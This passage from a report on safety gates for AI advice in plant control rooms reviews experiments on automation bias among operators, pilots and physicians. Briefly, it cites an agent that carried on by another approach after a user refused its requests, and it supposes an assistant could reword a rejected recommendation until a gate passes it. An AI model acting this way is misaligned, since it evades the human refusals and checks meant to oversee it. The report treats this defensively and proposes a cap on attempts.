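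The first group had to approve or deny every action. For the second group, a model let eight actions run and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaches, to participants. The third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing whether to allow each kind, require approval each time or never allow it. When participants were asked to approve an overreach, they did so 40% of the time in the first group, 46% in the second and 67% in the third.

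The 67% is not a fair comparison, because people in that group saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about. The group with the model is the most relevant to a safety gate. Seven of the ten questions in that group were justified, but there was no sign that better-targeted questions made people more careful. Some approvals were reasonable, since an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight could be helpful, and 90% of the people asked about that call approved it. When that question is excluded, the approval rates were still 32%, 40% and 61%.

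These rates are closer to the third row of the earlier table, where asking is never worthwhile, than to the first. But Yan tested simple buttons for approving or denying an action. A check that makes an operator read a second instrument might work better, and trained operators might respond differently from members of the public.

Professional software users have similar problems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases approval was automatic, for example because users had turned off the prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so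 they do not show how often review prevents damage.

When hazards are rare, a gate that catches nearly all of them will give mostly false warnings. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes a "cry-wolf effect", in which operators start to ignore the automation after false alarms, and notes that false alarms are common in air traffic control conflict alerts. Setting the threshold low to catch more hazards can therefore make real warnings less effective.

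Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed mathematically that the best threshold for an alarm alone is generally not the best for the alarm and the operator together. They recommend taking the operator's workload into account when setting the threshold. However, *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) concludes that users often cannot identify the best setting, partly because the necessary information is hard to collect, so this recommendation does not imply that each operator should adjust the threshold.

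One way to reduce the burden is to save the demanding checks for actions that are hard to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing users whether they could reverse an action and asking for additional confirmation when they could not. In a plant, opening a valve that the operator can close again might need no confirmation, while injecting a chemical that would put the reactor out of service for weeks would need a thorough check.

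### When the gate withholds, delays or fails

Withheld advice can cause an omission error if the operator reads the assistant's silence as an all-clear. If this adds a loss of W whenever the withheld advice was correct, the threshold for showing advice becomes (B + W) ÷ (B + W + fH). With B and W both at 1, H at 200 and f at 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.048 to 0.091. The gate should then let more wrong advice through, because withholding correct advice does more harm. Telling the operator that the gate has withheld a recommendation, and why, would reduce W without letting more wrong advice through, but it adds another message to read.

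Withholding a recommendation may also not stop the assistant from trying again. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a user refused several requests and found that the agent carried on with another approach. An assistant could similarly get past a gate by rewording a rejected recommendation until it passes. A cap on the number of attempts, like the one in the chemical-plant software, would limit this.

A slow gate can delay advice until it is too late to act. Safety Sentry took 1.57 seconds per step, which is fast enough for most control-room advice. The chemical-plant assistant and its digital twin took minutes, which could be too slow in the fastest emergencies. Kim and colleagues therefore want the action gate to apply cautious limits while the slower decision gate is still running. An advisory system could instead show the diagnosis immediately, labelled as unchecked, and hold back the proposed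 action until the gate has finished.

Designers also have to choose what happens when the gate stops working. SafeGate rejects a plan if repeated attempts to repair it fail, and it halts the robot if a safety condition fails during a task. Yan's prototype asks the user whenever the model that classifies actions fails, gives an invalid answer or reports low confidence. In a simulation, sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced the share of forbidden tools that could run without review only from 14% to 11%, and raised the share of needless interruptions from 4% to 7%. The model made most of its errors with high confidence, so this fallback did not catch them.

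If the gate fails or exceeds its time limit, the safest fallback is probably to withhold proposed actions, show clearly that the gate is out of service and return the operator to the written procedures and ordinary alarms. A control room cannot simply halt, and letting all advice through would be dangerous if operators believed the gate was still checking it. This fallback works only if operators practise running the plant without the assistant.

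### Rare accidents and fixed limits

The threshold formula becomes hard to use when the possible harm is extreme. If H is a million times B and f is 0.1, the threshold is about one in 100,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below this would take about 300,000 independent recommendations without an error, which is more than any plant will collect for one kind of emergency.

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, object more generally that nobody can list all the possible failures of language models or estimate their frequencies reliably. Conventional risk analysis needs both, because it multiplies the frequency of each possible accident by its consequences and adds up the results. Gutfraind and Bier recommend more than 100 strategies that do not need these numbers. The strategies come from engineering and other fields, and include safety margins,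 several layers of protection and designs that fail into a safe state.

On the Texas test loop, for example, the coolant limit was 80°C. A designer could add a margin of 5°C and block any action that would take the forecast temperature above 75°C, regardless of the model's confidence. The margin would also have to cover errors in the digital twin's forecast. This limit could block even unanticipated mistakes if they raised the forecast temperature above 75°C, but it would not catch a wrong diagnosis that led to an action within the limits.

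The evidence for applying these strategies to language models is still thin. Gutfraind and Bier cite a project to reduce false answers from a model that searched a knowledge base. Reviewers judged 15% of the strategies both highly promising and new to the project, which shows that the list can supply ideas but not that it prevents accidents. Gutfraind and Bier also warn that overlapping safety systems can create new failures, as happened in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Fixed limits can cause harm too. A rule that always stopped the Shuttle's engines after a fault could have brought the crew down in the ocean.

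Plants can use both fixed limits and probabilities. Gutfraind and Bier expect estimates to become more useful as data accumulate, and say that probabilistic methods may then reduce risk at a lower cost. A gate could first block any action that breaks a fixed limit, then use the estimated chance of error to pass, question or withhold the rest. The limits would cover catastrophic cases, for which there are too few data, and the cost-based thresholds would apply to frequent, recoverable errors that a plant can count. The combination would still need its own test, because the chemical-plant simulations showed that an extra check does not always make a plant safer.

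## How often operators follow wrong automated advice

The threshold calculations used assumed follow rates, but psychologists have been measuring these rates in simulators since the 1990s. The aids they tested were much simpler than a language model and displayed a short diagnosis or instruction while people controlled a simulated aircraft or plant. People followed between about 5% and 74% of the wrong advice, depending on the experiment and the group. The rate seems to depend partly on whether people had already seen the aid make the same kind of mistake.

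### Students in a flight simulator

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the method. Eighty students each used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

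The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It gave no instruction for six, and its instructions for another six contradicted the gauges or the map. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make mistakes and that the other instruments were always right.

On average, students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Of the 39 students in the analysis, nine followed all six and one rejected them all. Students with the aid also missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3% for students without an aid. Both the commission and omission error rates are high, given that the correct information was on the same screen.

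The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when 94% of its instructions were correct. Those who thought it made more mistakes followed fewer wrong instructions. However, how often students followed wrong instructions was more closely related to whether they felt the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map (a correlation of 0.66). An operator who knows that an assistant is sometimes wrong may still rely on it to do the monitoring.

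Even so, the aid helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, and those without it to 83.7. The aid raised the rate of correct responses by about 13 percentage points when it worked and lowered it by about 52 when it failed. If those effects held at other failure rates, the aid would do more good than harm as long as it failed on fewer than about 20% of events, assuming all mistakes are equally serious. If mistakes caused by the aid's failures were ten times as serious as others, the break-even point would fall to 2.4%.

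Skitka also tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Overall, the crews followed 54% of the wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding a second crew member, who had to solve arithmetic problems as well as watch instruments. Students who were told in training that they must verify the instructions followed 55% of the wrong ones, against 64% after ordinary training, but this difference could be due to chance. Training that explained commission and omission errors and how to avoid them reduced the figure to 43%. None of the remedies reduced omission errors. A gate that only labels risky advice "please verify" would therefore probably achieve little.

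### One wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied fault diagnosis, which is much harder than pressing a button when a gauge turns red and closer to a control-room operator's work. They trained 56 engineering students to look after the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When an alarm came on, participants had to work out which of nine faults had occurred, such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor, and order the right repair. During the 60-second repair, they controlled the affected equipment by hand. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to a signal that appeared at random.

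Each of the four groups had 14 people. One group worked without an aid. A second had an aid that displayed a diagnosis, a third had one that also listed the necessary actions, and the fourth had one that carried out those actions once the participant confirmed the diagnosis. Everyone had learned the system in a four-and-a-half-hour session and passed a test on it. The researchers told participants that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Participants could get the data they needed for the check with a few mouse clicks.

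The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over about two hours, and then it got one wrong.

| Group | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis and automatic action after confirmation | 5 of 14 (36%) |

Without an aid, 13 of 14 people diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard. Across the three aids, 18 of 42 people (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. This is the rate used for the second control room in the threshold example. With so few participants, the true rate for similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 58%. The differences between the aids could also be due to chance.

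A wrong repair order had mild consequences in this simulation. The alarm stayed red, and the participant had to keep controlling the system by hand until a correct repair was complete. Some participants may have decided that trying the aid's suggestion was quicker than checking it thoroughly. People might be more careful when a wrong action could destroy equipment, but the experiment cannot show how much more.

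The benefits of the aids were also large. In the first block, when everyone worked by hand, the groups diagnosed between 81% and 87% of the faults correctly. With correct advice, they diagnosed about 100%, while the group that continued without an aid reached 91%. People with an aid also diagnosed faults faster and found the work less demanding. The aid that carried out the actions brought the largest improvements, but when participants returned to manual control, the group that had used it was slightly worse than before at keeping the oxygen level within its limits, while the groups with the other aids had improved.

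If people diagnose all faults correctly when the aid is right, 57% when it is wrong and 91% without it, the aid increases the number of correct diagnoses as long as it is wrong less than about 21% of the time. This is close to the break-even point in the flight experiment. A plant could therefore improve its average performance with an assistant that makes a few mistakes and still have more of the rare, serious errors that a safety gate is meant to prevent.

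### Looking without taking it in

People might follow wrong advice because they do not check it. They might also check it, notice a reading that contradicts it, and decide that the aid is more likely to be right, which psychologists call discounting the evidence. Or they might look at the contradictory reading but not take it in. A reminder to check would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the others.

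In the life-support experiment, the software recorded every click, so Manzey and colleagues could tell who had checked the diagnoses. Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had not opened all the data needed to test it, and the other 11 had. The people who spotted the error spent much longer on each reading than they had when the diagnoses were correct, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace.

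This suggested that some participants were doing the check as a routine without thinking about the results. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 engineering students and the most automated of the three aids. They stopped the simulation as soon as a participant accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the participant had looked at and what it showed.

Eleven people accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary data. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fit the aid's diagnosis, but it was much lower. The fifth remembered the contradictory readings but followed the aid anyway and could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

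The numbers are small, and the questions came after the decision, so someone who had just accepted a diagnosis might have remembered the readings as fitting it. But the time measurements from the first experiment also suggest that people missed the contradiction, since noticing and then overruling it would probably have taken them longer.

Skitka's report contains other evidence that discounting is not the main problem. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Each made 18 choices, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable and showed no overall preference for the computer. A similar study about a car warning also found no overall preference. Choices on paper are easier than choices while flying, but these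 results suggest that people can weigh conflicting evidence sensibly once they know about the conflict.

A record that the operator opened the second instrument therefore does not prove that the operator checked the advice. Suppose a safety gate had forced all 42 participants to open the necessary data, and all seven who had skipped some of it had spotted the error. The other 11 would still have followed the wrong diagnosis, and the follow rate would have fallen only from 43% to 26%. With the costs used earlier for a quick check, asking would be the best choice only when the chance of error was between 0.6% and 1.5%, a much narrower range than for the effective check in that example.

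### When people have seen the aid fail

The second experiment also measured how trust develops. Half of the 88 participants received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and the other half did not. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one at the end.

Nine of the 44 people (20%) who had not seen an earlier wrong diagnosis followed the final wrong one, compared with two of the 44 (5%) who had. The number of correct diagnoses just before the final one, five or 20, made no significant difference. People apparently came to over-rely on the aid without a long record of correct diagnoses, perhaps because it had also been right throughout the practice session.

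The early failure sharply reduced participants' trust in the aid, which they rated on a ten-point scale. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for that one failure. Even after their trust had largely returned, participants who had seen the early failure checked the aid more thoroughly than the others did, opening 97.4% of the necessary data throughout the session compared with 92.0%. An operator who reports trusting an assistant may therefore still be checking it carefully, so a plant should measure operators' checking as well as their reported trust.

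These results support training operators with an aid that sometimes fails, but the benefit depends on the type of failure. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment on the life-support simulation with 24 engineering students, one of whom was excluded. All were warned that the aid could fail. For about half, it also failed to announce two of the ten faults during training. In the test that followed, the aid missed two more faults and later gave one wrong diagnosis.

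The training worked well against missed alarms. The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 80% of the people who had received only the warning failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The second time, when both groups had already seen the aid miss a fault, the figures were 22% and 18%.

It did not help participants reject wrong diagnoses. At the end of the test, 74% followed one, even though the aid had failed to announce another fault immediately before. The groups barely differed. Most of those who followed the diagnosis had not checked it fully, although about a fifth had opened all the relevant data. They seem to have learned that the aid could miss faults without becoming more suspicious of its diagnoses.

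An earlier experiment by the same group found the reverse. Participants who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no warning. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend training with failures of every function. For a language-model assistant, that would mean showing operators wrong diagnoses, wrong actions and missing warnings.

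This creates a problem for safety gates, because a gate that withholds most wrong advice also gives operators fewer chances to see the assistant fail. Suppose an assistant makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong. Without a gate, about 1 in 50 recommendations the operator sees is wrong. If a gate withholds 180 of the wrong recommendations and 490 correct ones, that falls to about 1 in 470.

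Operators without a gate might come to act like the students who had seen a wrong diagnosis, and operators with one like the students who had not. The first group would then follow about nine of 200 wrong recommendations (5%), and the second about four of 20 (20%). The gate would still prevent harm, but it would reduce wrong actions by only about half, even though it cut wrong recommendations by 90%. The student rates may not apply to operators, and training with deliberate failures could restore some of the lost caution.

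### Diagnoses and direct instructions

Some designers hope an assistant will be safer if it only diagnoses the problem and leaves the choice of action to the operator. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested this with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that identified the icing condition, such as ice on the wings or tail, and nine had a command display that also recommended a response.

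Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, the pilots did worse than those without an aid, and their performance dropped more with the command display. According to Manzey and colleagues, the pilots went wrong mainly because they followed the display even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

Manzey and colleagues also describe a 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman on command-and-control decisions. It compared an aid that helped analyze information with three aids that helped to different degrees with the decision itself. All four improved decisions when their advice was right. Wrong advice harmed decisions most when the aid recommended a single decision as the best.

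The life-support experiment found no such difference, as the table of its three groups shows. One possible reason is that every aid gave a specific diagnosis, which largely determined the repair, so adding a list of actions did little to change the main decision. By contrast, a pilot who received only a diagnosis still had to think of the right response, and may have had more chance to notice that something was wrong. The groups in the life-support experiment were also too small to rule out a moderate difference.

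To confirm the most complicated diagnoses, participants had to try control actions and watch the effect as well as read instruments. Those with the more automated aid, which would carry out the repair for them, were more likely to skip these tests. Restricting an assistant to diagnoses may therefore reduce over-reliance in some tasks, but a wrong diagnosis remains dangerous when the action follows almost automatically from it, as it nearly did in the interception of the Chinese ship.

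### Night work

Operators often work at night, when tiredness might make them rely more on an automated aid. The same Berlin laboratory tested this with 32 engineering students. Each completed one session during the day and another in the early morning after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave 36 correct diagnoses over the two sessions before it gave a wrong one near the end of the second. Half the students had the daytime session second, so half met the wrong diagnosis during the day and half in the early morning.

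Seven of the 16 people tested during the day followed the wrong advice, but only one of the 16 tested at night did. The tired night group opened more of the necessary data (97%, compared with 92% for the day group) and took longer before ordering a repair. They seem to have known they were impaired and compensated by being more careful.

The extra care at night took effort, as participants found the work more demanding and responded more slowly to the secondary signal. Those with the more automated aid also had more trouble diagnosing faults by hand once it was no longer available. The extra care might disappear in an emergency with many competing tasks, or after weeks of night shifts. The result gives reason to doubt that tiredness always increases over-reliance, but the study is much too small to show that tired operators are safer.

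### Students, professionals and the first failure

The follow rates vary so much that no single figure can represent operators in general.

| Experiment | Participants with an aid | Aid's record before or around the wrong advice | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, with and without an aid | 39 students | Six wrong instructions among many correct ones | 65% |
| Skitka, one- and two-person crews | 144 students | Six wrong instructions among many correct ones | 54% |
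| Earlier Berlin training experiment | 24 students | Some had met wrong diagnoses in training | 21% |
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 students | Missed alarms but no wrong diagnosis | 74% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 students | 18 correct diagnoses | 43% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 44 students | Five or 20 correct diagnoses | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 44 students | One wrong diagnosis, then five or 20 correct ones | 5% |
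| Berlin sleep-loss experiment, day | 16 students | 36 correct diagnoses | 44% |
| Berlin sleep-loss experiment, night | 16 students | 36 correct diagnoses | 6% |

These results may not apply to professionals, who have years of experience and more to lose. Most of the participants were students who met a single wrong diagnosis after a few hours of practice. A single failure also shows only how people react to a surprise, and the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues shows that they can be much more careful the next time.

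Experiments with professional pilots suggest that experience does not prevent operators from following wrong automated advice. In a study by Skitka's group, described in Aviation Today, pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the researchers reminded them of five signs of an engine fire besides the warning message. When the warning system then falsely reported a fire, nearly all of them shut down an engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to keep the engine running if there were no other signs.

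That study had no comparison group without the warning system, so it cannot show how much of the error came from automation. In a study by other researchers, which Aviation Today also describes, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with paper checklists. In the icing experiment, professional pilots performed worse with inaccurate advice than with no aid.

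Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded from a research review that automation bias affects beginners and experts, both individually and in teams. They also found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that practice alone does not fix this. Control-room emergencies usually involve many competing tasks.

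The review also concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This can be reconciled with the experimental results if "prevent" means eliminate. Some kinds of training clearly reduced errors, but even the students who had seen a wrong diagnosis sometimes followed another. Two years after the review, Manzey and colleagues suggested exposure to failures as a way to reduce the bias.

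The objection about a single failure is more serious, but it applies less to a system with a good gate. If wrong advice rarely gets through, an operator may first see a convincing wrong diagnosis in a real emergency, much as the students first saw one in the experiment. People also learn little from repeated failures if they never find out about them. The students in the flight experiment followed 65% of wrong instructions over six opportunities, and Skitka's report mentions feedback only for the practice trials. In the life-support simulation, by contrast, the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair.

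None of these experiments tested licensed operators of reactors, power grids or chemical plants. Manzey and colleagues also point out that people normally come to rely on automation over months or years, whereas their participants had only hours. Longer experience could make operators more trusting of an assistant that is nearly always right, or more aware of its typical mistakes.

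## What changes when the advice comes from modern AI

Unlike the aids in the classic experiments, language models give reasons for their advice and answer questions about it. Researchers have tested a modern AI recommender on people in a simulated control room, but only with advice the researchers considered correct. Most recent experiments with wrong advice come from medicine, and they show that wrong AI advice can make trained professionals much less accurate. However, AI support improved cancer detection in a large screening trial.

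### Good advice in a simulated chemical plant

The study closest to a real control room is *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), from the Politecnico di Torino and Technological University Dublin. Ninety-two people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, were split into four groups of 23 and ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The first group had paper procedures and an alarm list without priorities. The second had alarms coloured by priority, and the third had the coloured alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had everything the third had plus an AI recommender, so comparing these two groups shows what the recommender added.

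The recommender was not a language model. Its main component was a dynamic influence diagram, a Bayesian network that also includes possible decisions, their costs and a series of time steps. It identified the fault and showed only the steps of the procedure that were needed. If a step required a precise setting, such as a valve position, a second program that had learned by trial and error proposed a value. The software showed this value only if it fell within the influence diagram's recommended range, and otherwise showed the range. The influence diagram, which was built from the plant's physical equations, therefore acted as a small safety gate on the second program. Participants carried out the advice themselves.

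Two of the three test scenarios involved falling pressure in the methanol tank, which could let in air and create a flammable mixture. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms. Participants could not repair the fault from the control room, so they had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18-minute test ended.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results of 87 participants. In both tank scenarios, the group with the recommender reacted faster, restored the pressure sooner and had fewer alarms than the group with on-screen procedures alone. In the second tank scenario, the recommender group also made more accurate adjustments and had less dangerous outcomes. In the alarm flood, the only measurable difference was that the recommender group acknowledged more alarms. The share of participants who failed did not differ significantly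 between the two groups in any scenario, but groups of 21 are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

The alarm flood may have left people too little time to use advice from any source. A supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them attended only to that alarm (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*).

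The recommender may also have reduced situation awareness, a person's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared a group that had the recommender with a group that had only on-screen procedures. The researchers measured situation awareness partly by questioning participants during each scenario. The recommender group reported a lower average workload but scored lower on situation awareness. Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract and conclusion that awareness rose, which contradicts their results.

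People with the recommender looked at its suggestions more than at the procedures, so they may have learned less about the plant. But among them, those who followed the suggestions more closely tended to have higher awareness, so the recommender's effect may have depended on how people used it.

None of these papers reports a test with deliberately wrong recommendations. Abbas and colleagues treated the advice as optimal and counted departures from it as errors, so a participant who sensibly rejected bad advice would have scored poorly. Their experiment therefore shows some benefits of good advice but doesn't measure how often people follow wrong advice.

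The experiment does show that people can neglect good advice. Amazu and colleagues observed that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures, and that some used the AI only when they lacked the time to follow a full procedure. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted and stopped using the AI. If operators also use an assistant mainly when they are short of time, they will rely on it most when they are least able to check its advice.

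Abbas and colleagues also trained software to recognise when a participant was heading for failure in the alarm flood, using plant readings, alarms and the participant's actions. They report 95.8% accuracy. A gate like the nuclear prototype could use such a warning to detect an overloaded operator. However, the researchers have not yet tested the predictions in real time with people at the controls.

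### Wrong advice to doctors

Doctors, like operators, are trained professionals who remain responsible for the final decision. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of wrong advice from a language model. The model was ChatGPT-4o, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the study's design. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult the model's suggestions. One group received the suggestions unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

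The physicians who received the altered suggestions reasoned less accurately, averaging 73.3% compared with 84.9% in the other group, according to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx. The newsletter also reports a drop of 14 percentage points, which may be statistically adjusted, since the two averages differ by 11.6 points. These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the misled group's accuracy on the other three was about 62%.

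The trial shows that training and the freedom to ignore the model were not enough to protect these physicians from wrong advice. It does not show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice, because both groups had access to the model. Some of the difference between the groups may come from losing the model's help on three cases rather than from being misled. The trial also does not show whether the training helped, since everyone had received it.

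In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 radiology residents (doctors training as specialists). A language model wrote 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, and two radiologists checked them and decided the correct answers. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation. Every case had one version with a suitable estimate and another with a deliberately wrong one, and each resident saw only one version of each case. The residents rated how suspicious the findings were and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

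In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, 27 radiologists read 50 real mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Decision | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
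|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents | What to do next | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | What to do next | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Rating of the mammogram | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | Rating of the mammogram | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Rating of the mammogram | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped in both studies, but it protected the advanced residents almost completely and the very experienced radiologists only partly. This is possibly because the residents read written findings, while the radiologists interpreted images, where a suggestion can influence what a person sees. The residents also had more reason to be suspicious, because the estimates shown to them were wrong half the time, often by a wide margin, while the radiologists had first seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

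The residents' confidence ratings suggest that people sometimes follow advice even when they doubt it. On a five-point scale, the advanced residents' median confidence in the AI estimate fell from 5 when it was right to 1 when it was wrong. Early-stage residents' confidence fell only from 4 to 3. When the AI wrongly rated a cancer as lower risk, they recommended the right next step in 48% of cases, compared with 92% when the estimate was right. An operator with a vague doubt about a recommendation may likewise follow it for lack of a better explanation.

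Neither study measured how the same doctors would have done without advice. The falls in accuracy therefore combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice, so they do not measure how often doctors followed the advice.

### Over-reliance alongside a net benefit

Like the simpler aids, AI support can make people perform better overall even if they rely on it too much. A Swedish trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026. Sánchez reports that screening with AI support found 80.5% of the cancers detected at screening or before the next round, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer received a negative result. AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by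 44%.

Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were slightly less common with AI support, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm. The trial is still much stronger evidence of benefit than the experiments above are of harm, because it took place in a working screening programme.

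A much smaller experiment, also described by Sánchez, shows how over-reliance might persist even when AI brings such a benefit. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service each read 60 examinations with and without AI. With AI, they made omission errors. When it failed to mark a cancer, their median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they worked alone.

The two results can both be true. Suppose the AI marks 85% of cancers and readers find 88% of the marked ones (both figures are invented). The table combines these figures with the detection rates for unmarked cancers from the small experiment and the overall rate for standard reading from the Swedish trial.

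| Out of 1,000 cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 850 that the AI marks | 631 | 748 |
| 150 that the AI does not mark | 107 | 59 |
| All 1,000 | 738 | 807 |

The readers find 69 more cancers overall but miss 48 that they would have found alone. With these figures, the AI would do more harm than good if it left more than about 29% of cancers unmarked. An average detection rate would not show the 48 additional misses. This matters more in a plant, where the misses could include the start of a major accident, than in screening, where one missed cancer is about as serious as another.

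### What is specific to language models

A language model gives fluent reasons, keeps an even tone across topics and can be questioned. All three features could affect how people treat its advice, but most of the evidence about them is indirect.

Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias, but none of the studies in the review tested this directly. The trial with deliberate errors cannot answer the question because both groups received advice from a language model. The breast-imaging study also provides little evidence about persuasive prose, because the residents saw mainly a percentage and a short interpretation. It does show that advice can mislead inexperienced people even without a long explanation.

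The mammogram experiment also suggests that people can over-rely on advice even when it isn't fluently worded, since the researchers' own suggestions had large effects. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount with either label, so part of the problem may be how people take advice when they are unsure, whoever gives it.

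Reasons might also help people catch mistakes. If an assistant gives low nitrogen flow as the cause of a pressure drop, the operator can check the flow meter and may find a normal reading. A bare instruction to open a valve gives the operator less to check. But an explanation written after the answer may not reflect how the system reached it. Sánchez warns that such explanations can increase trust without helping people recognise wrong advice. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the reasons include facts the operator can quickly check.

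There is some evidence that the quality of a model's answers can vary greatly between topics. Sánchez reports that experts who judged GPT-4's teaching summaries of 184 diseases found 56% good enough, 28% partly deficient and 16% inadequate. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models would probably do better. It is reasonable to assume that an even tone hides a model's weak subjects, but this effect was not measured. Sánchez does not report whether readers without expert knowledge could have picked out the inadequate summaries from the writing.

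Being able to ask questions could help operators, who could ask which readings contradict a diagnosis, but access to a model may not improve their decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work on difficult written cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

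The physicians could consult a model that was better at the task than they were, but they gained little from it. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but did not test either explanation. The trial also did not compare physicians who could question the model with physicians who could only read its answer, so it cannot show whether conversation helps. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, but the problem would remain if people still could not tell when to accept a model's advice.

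Sánchez suggests that the effort needed to check the AI's advice may explain why AI helped with mammograms but not with these diagnoses. A radiologist can quickly look at a region the AI marked. Checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making it, so a doctor who could not have reached the right diagnosis may also be unable to recognise it. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits control rooms well. An operator can confirm in seconds that a pump has stopped, but may need a full investigation to decide whether a falling pressure comes from a leak or a faulty controller.

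To isolate the effects specific to language models, an experiment would have to give people the same wrong recommendation in three forms: as a single line, with fluent reasons, and in a conversation where they can ask questions. None of the studies described here did this.

### How far the medical results apply to control rooms

Like the earlier studies of pilots, the medical experiments weaken the objection that only students follow wrong advice. Physicians and radiologists became less accurate even in their own field. The size of the effect is much harder to apply to operators, partly because 30% to 50% of the advice was wrong in the tests or groups that included errors. A well-tested assistant with a good gate would be wrong far less often, so operators might be less suspicious of it than the doctors were.

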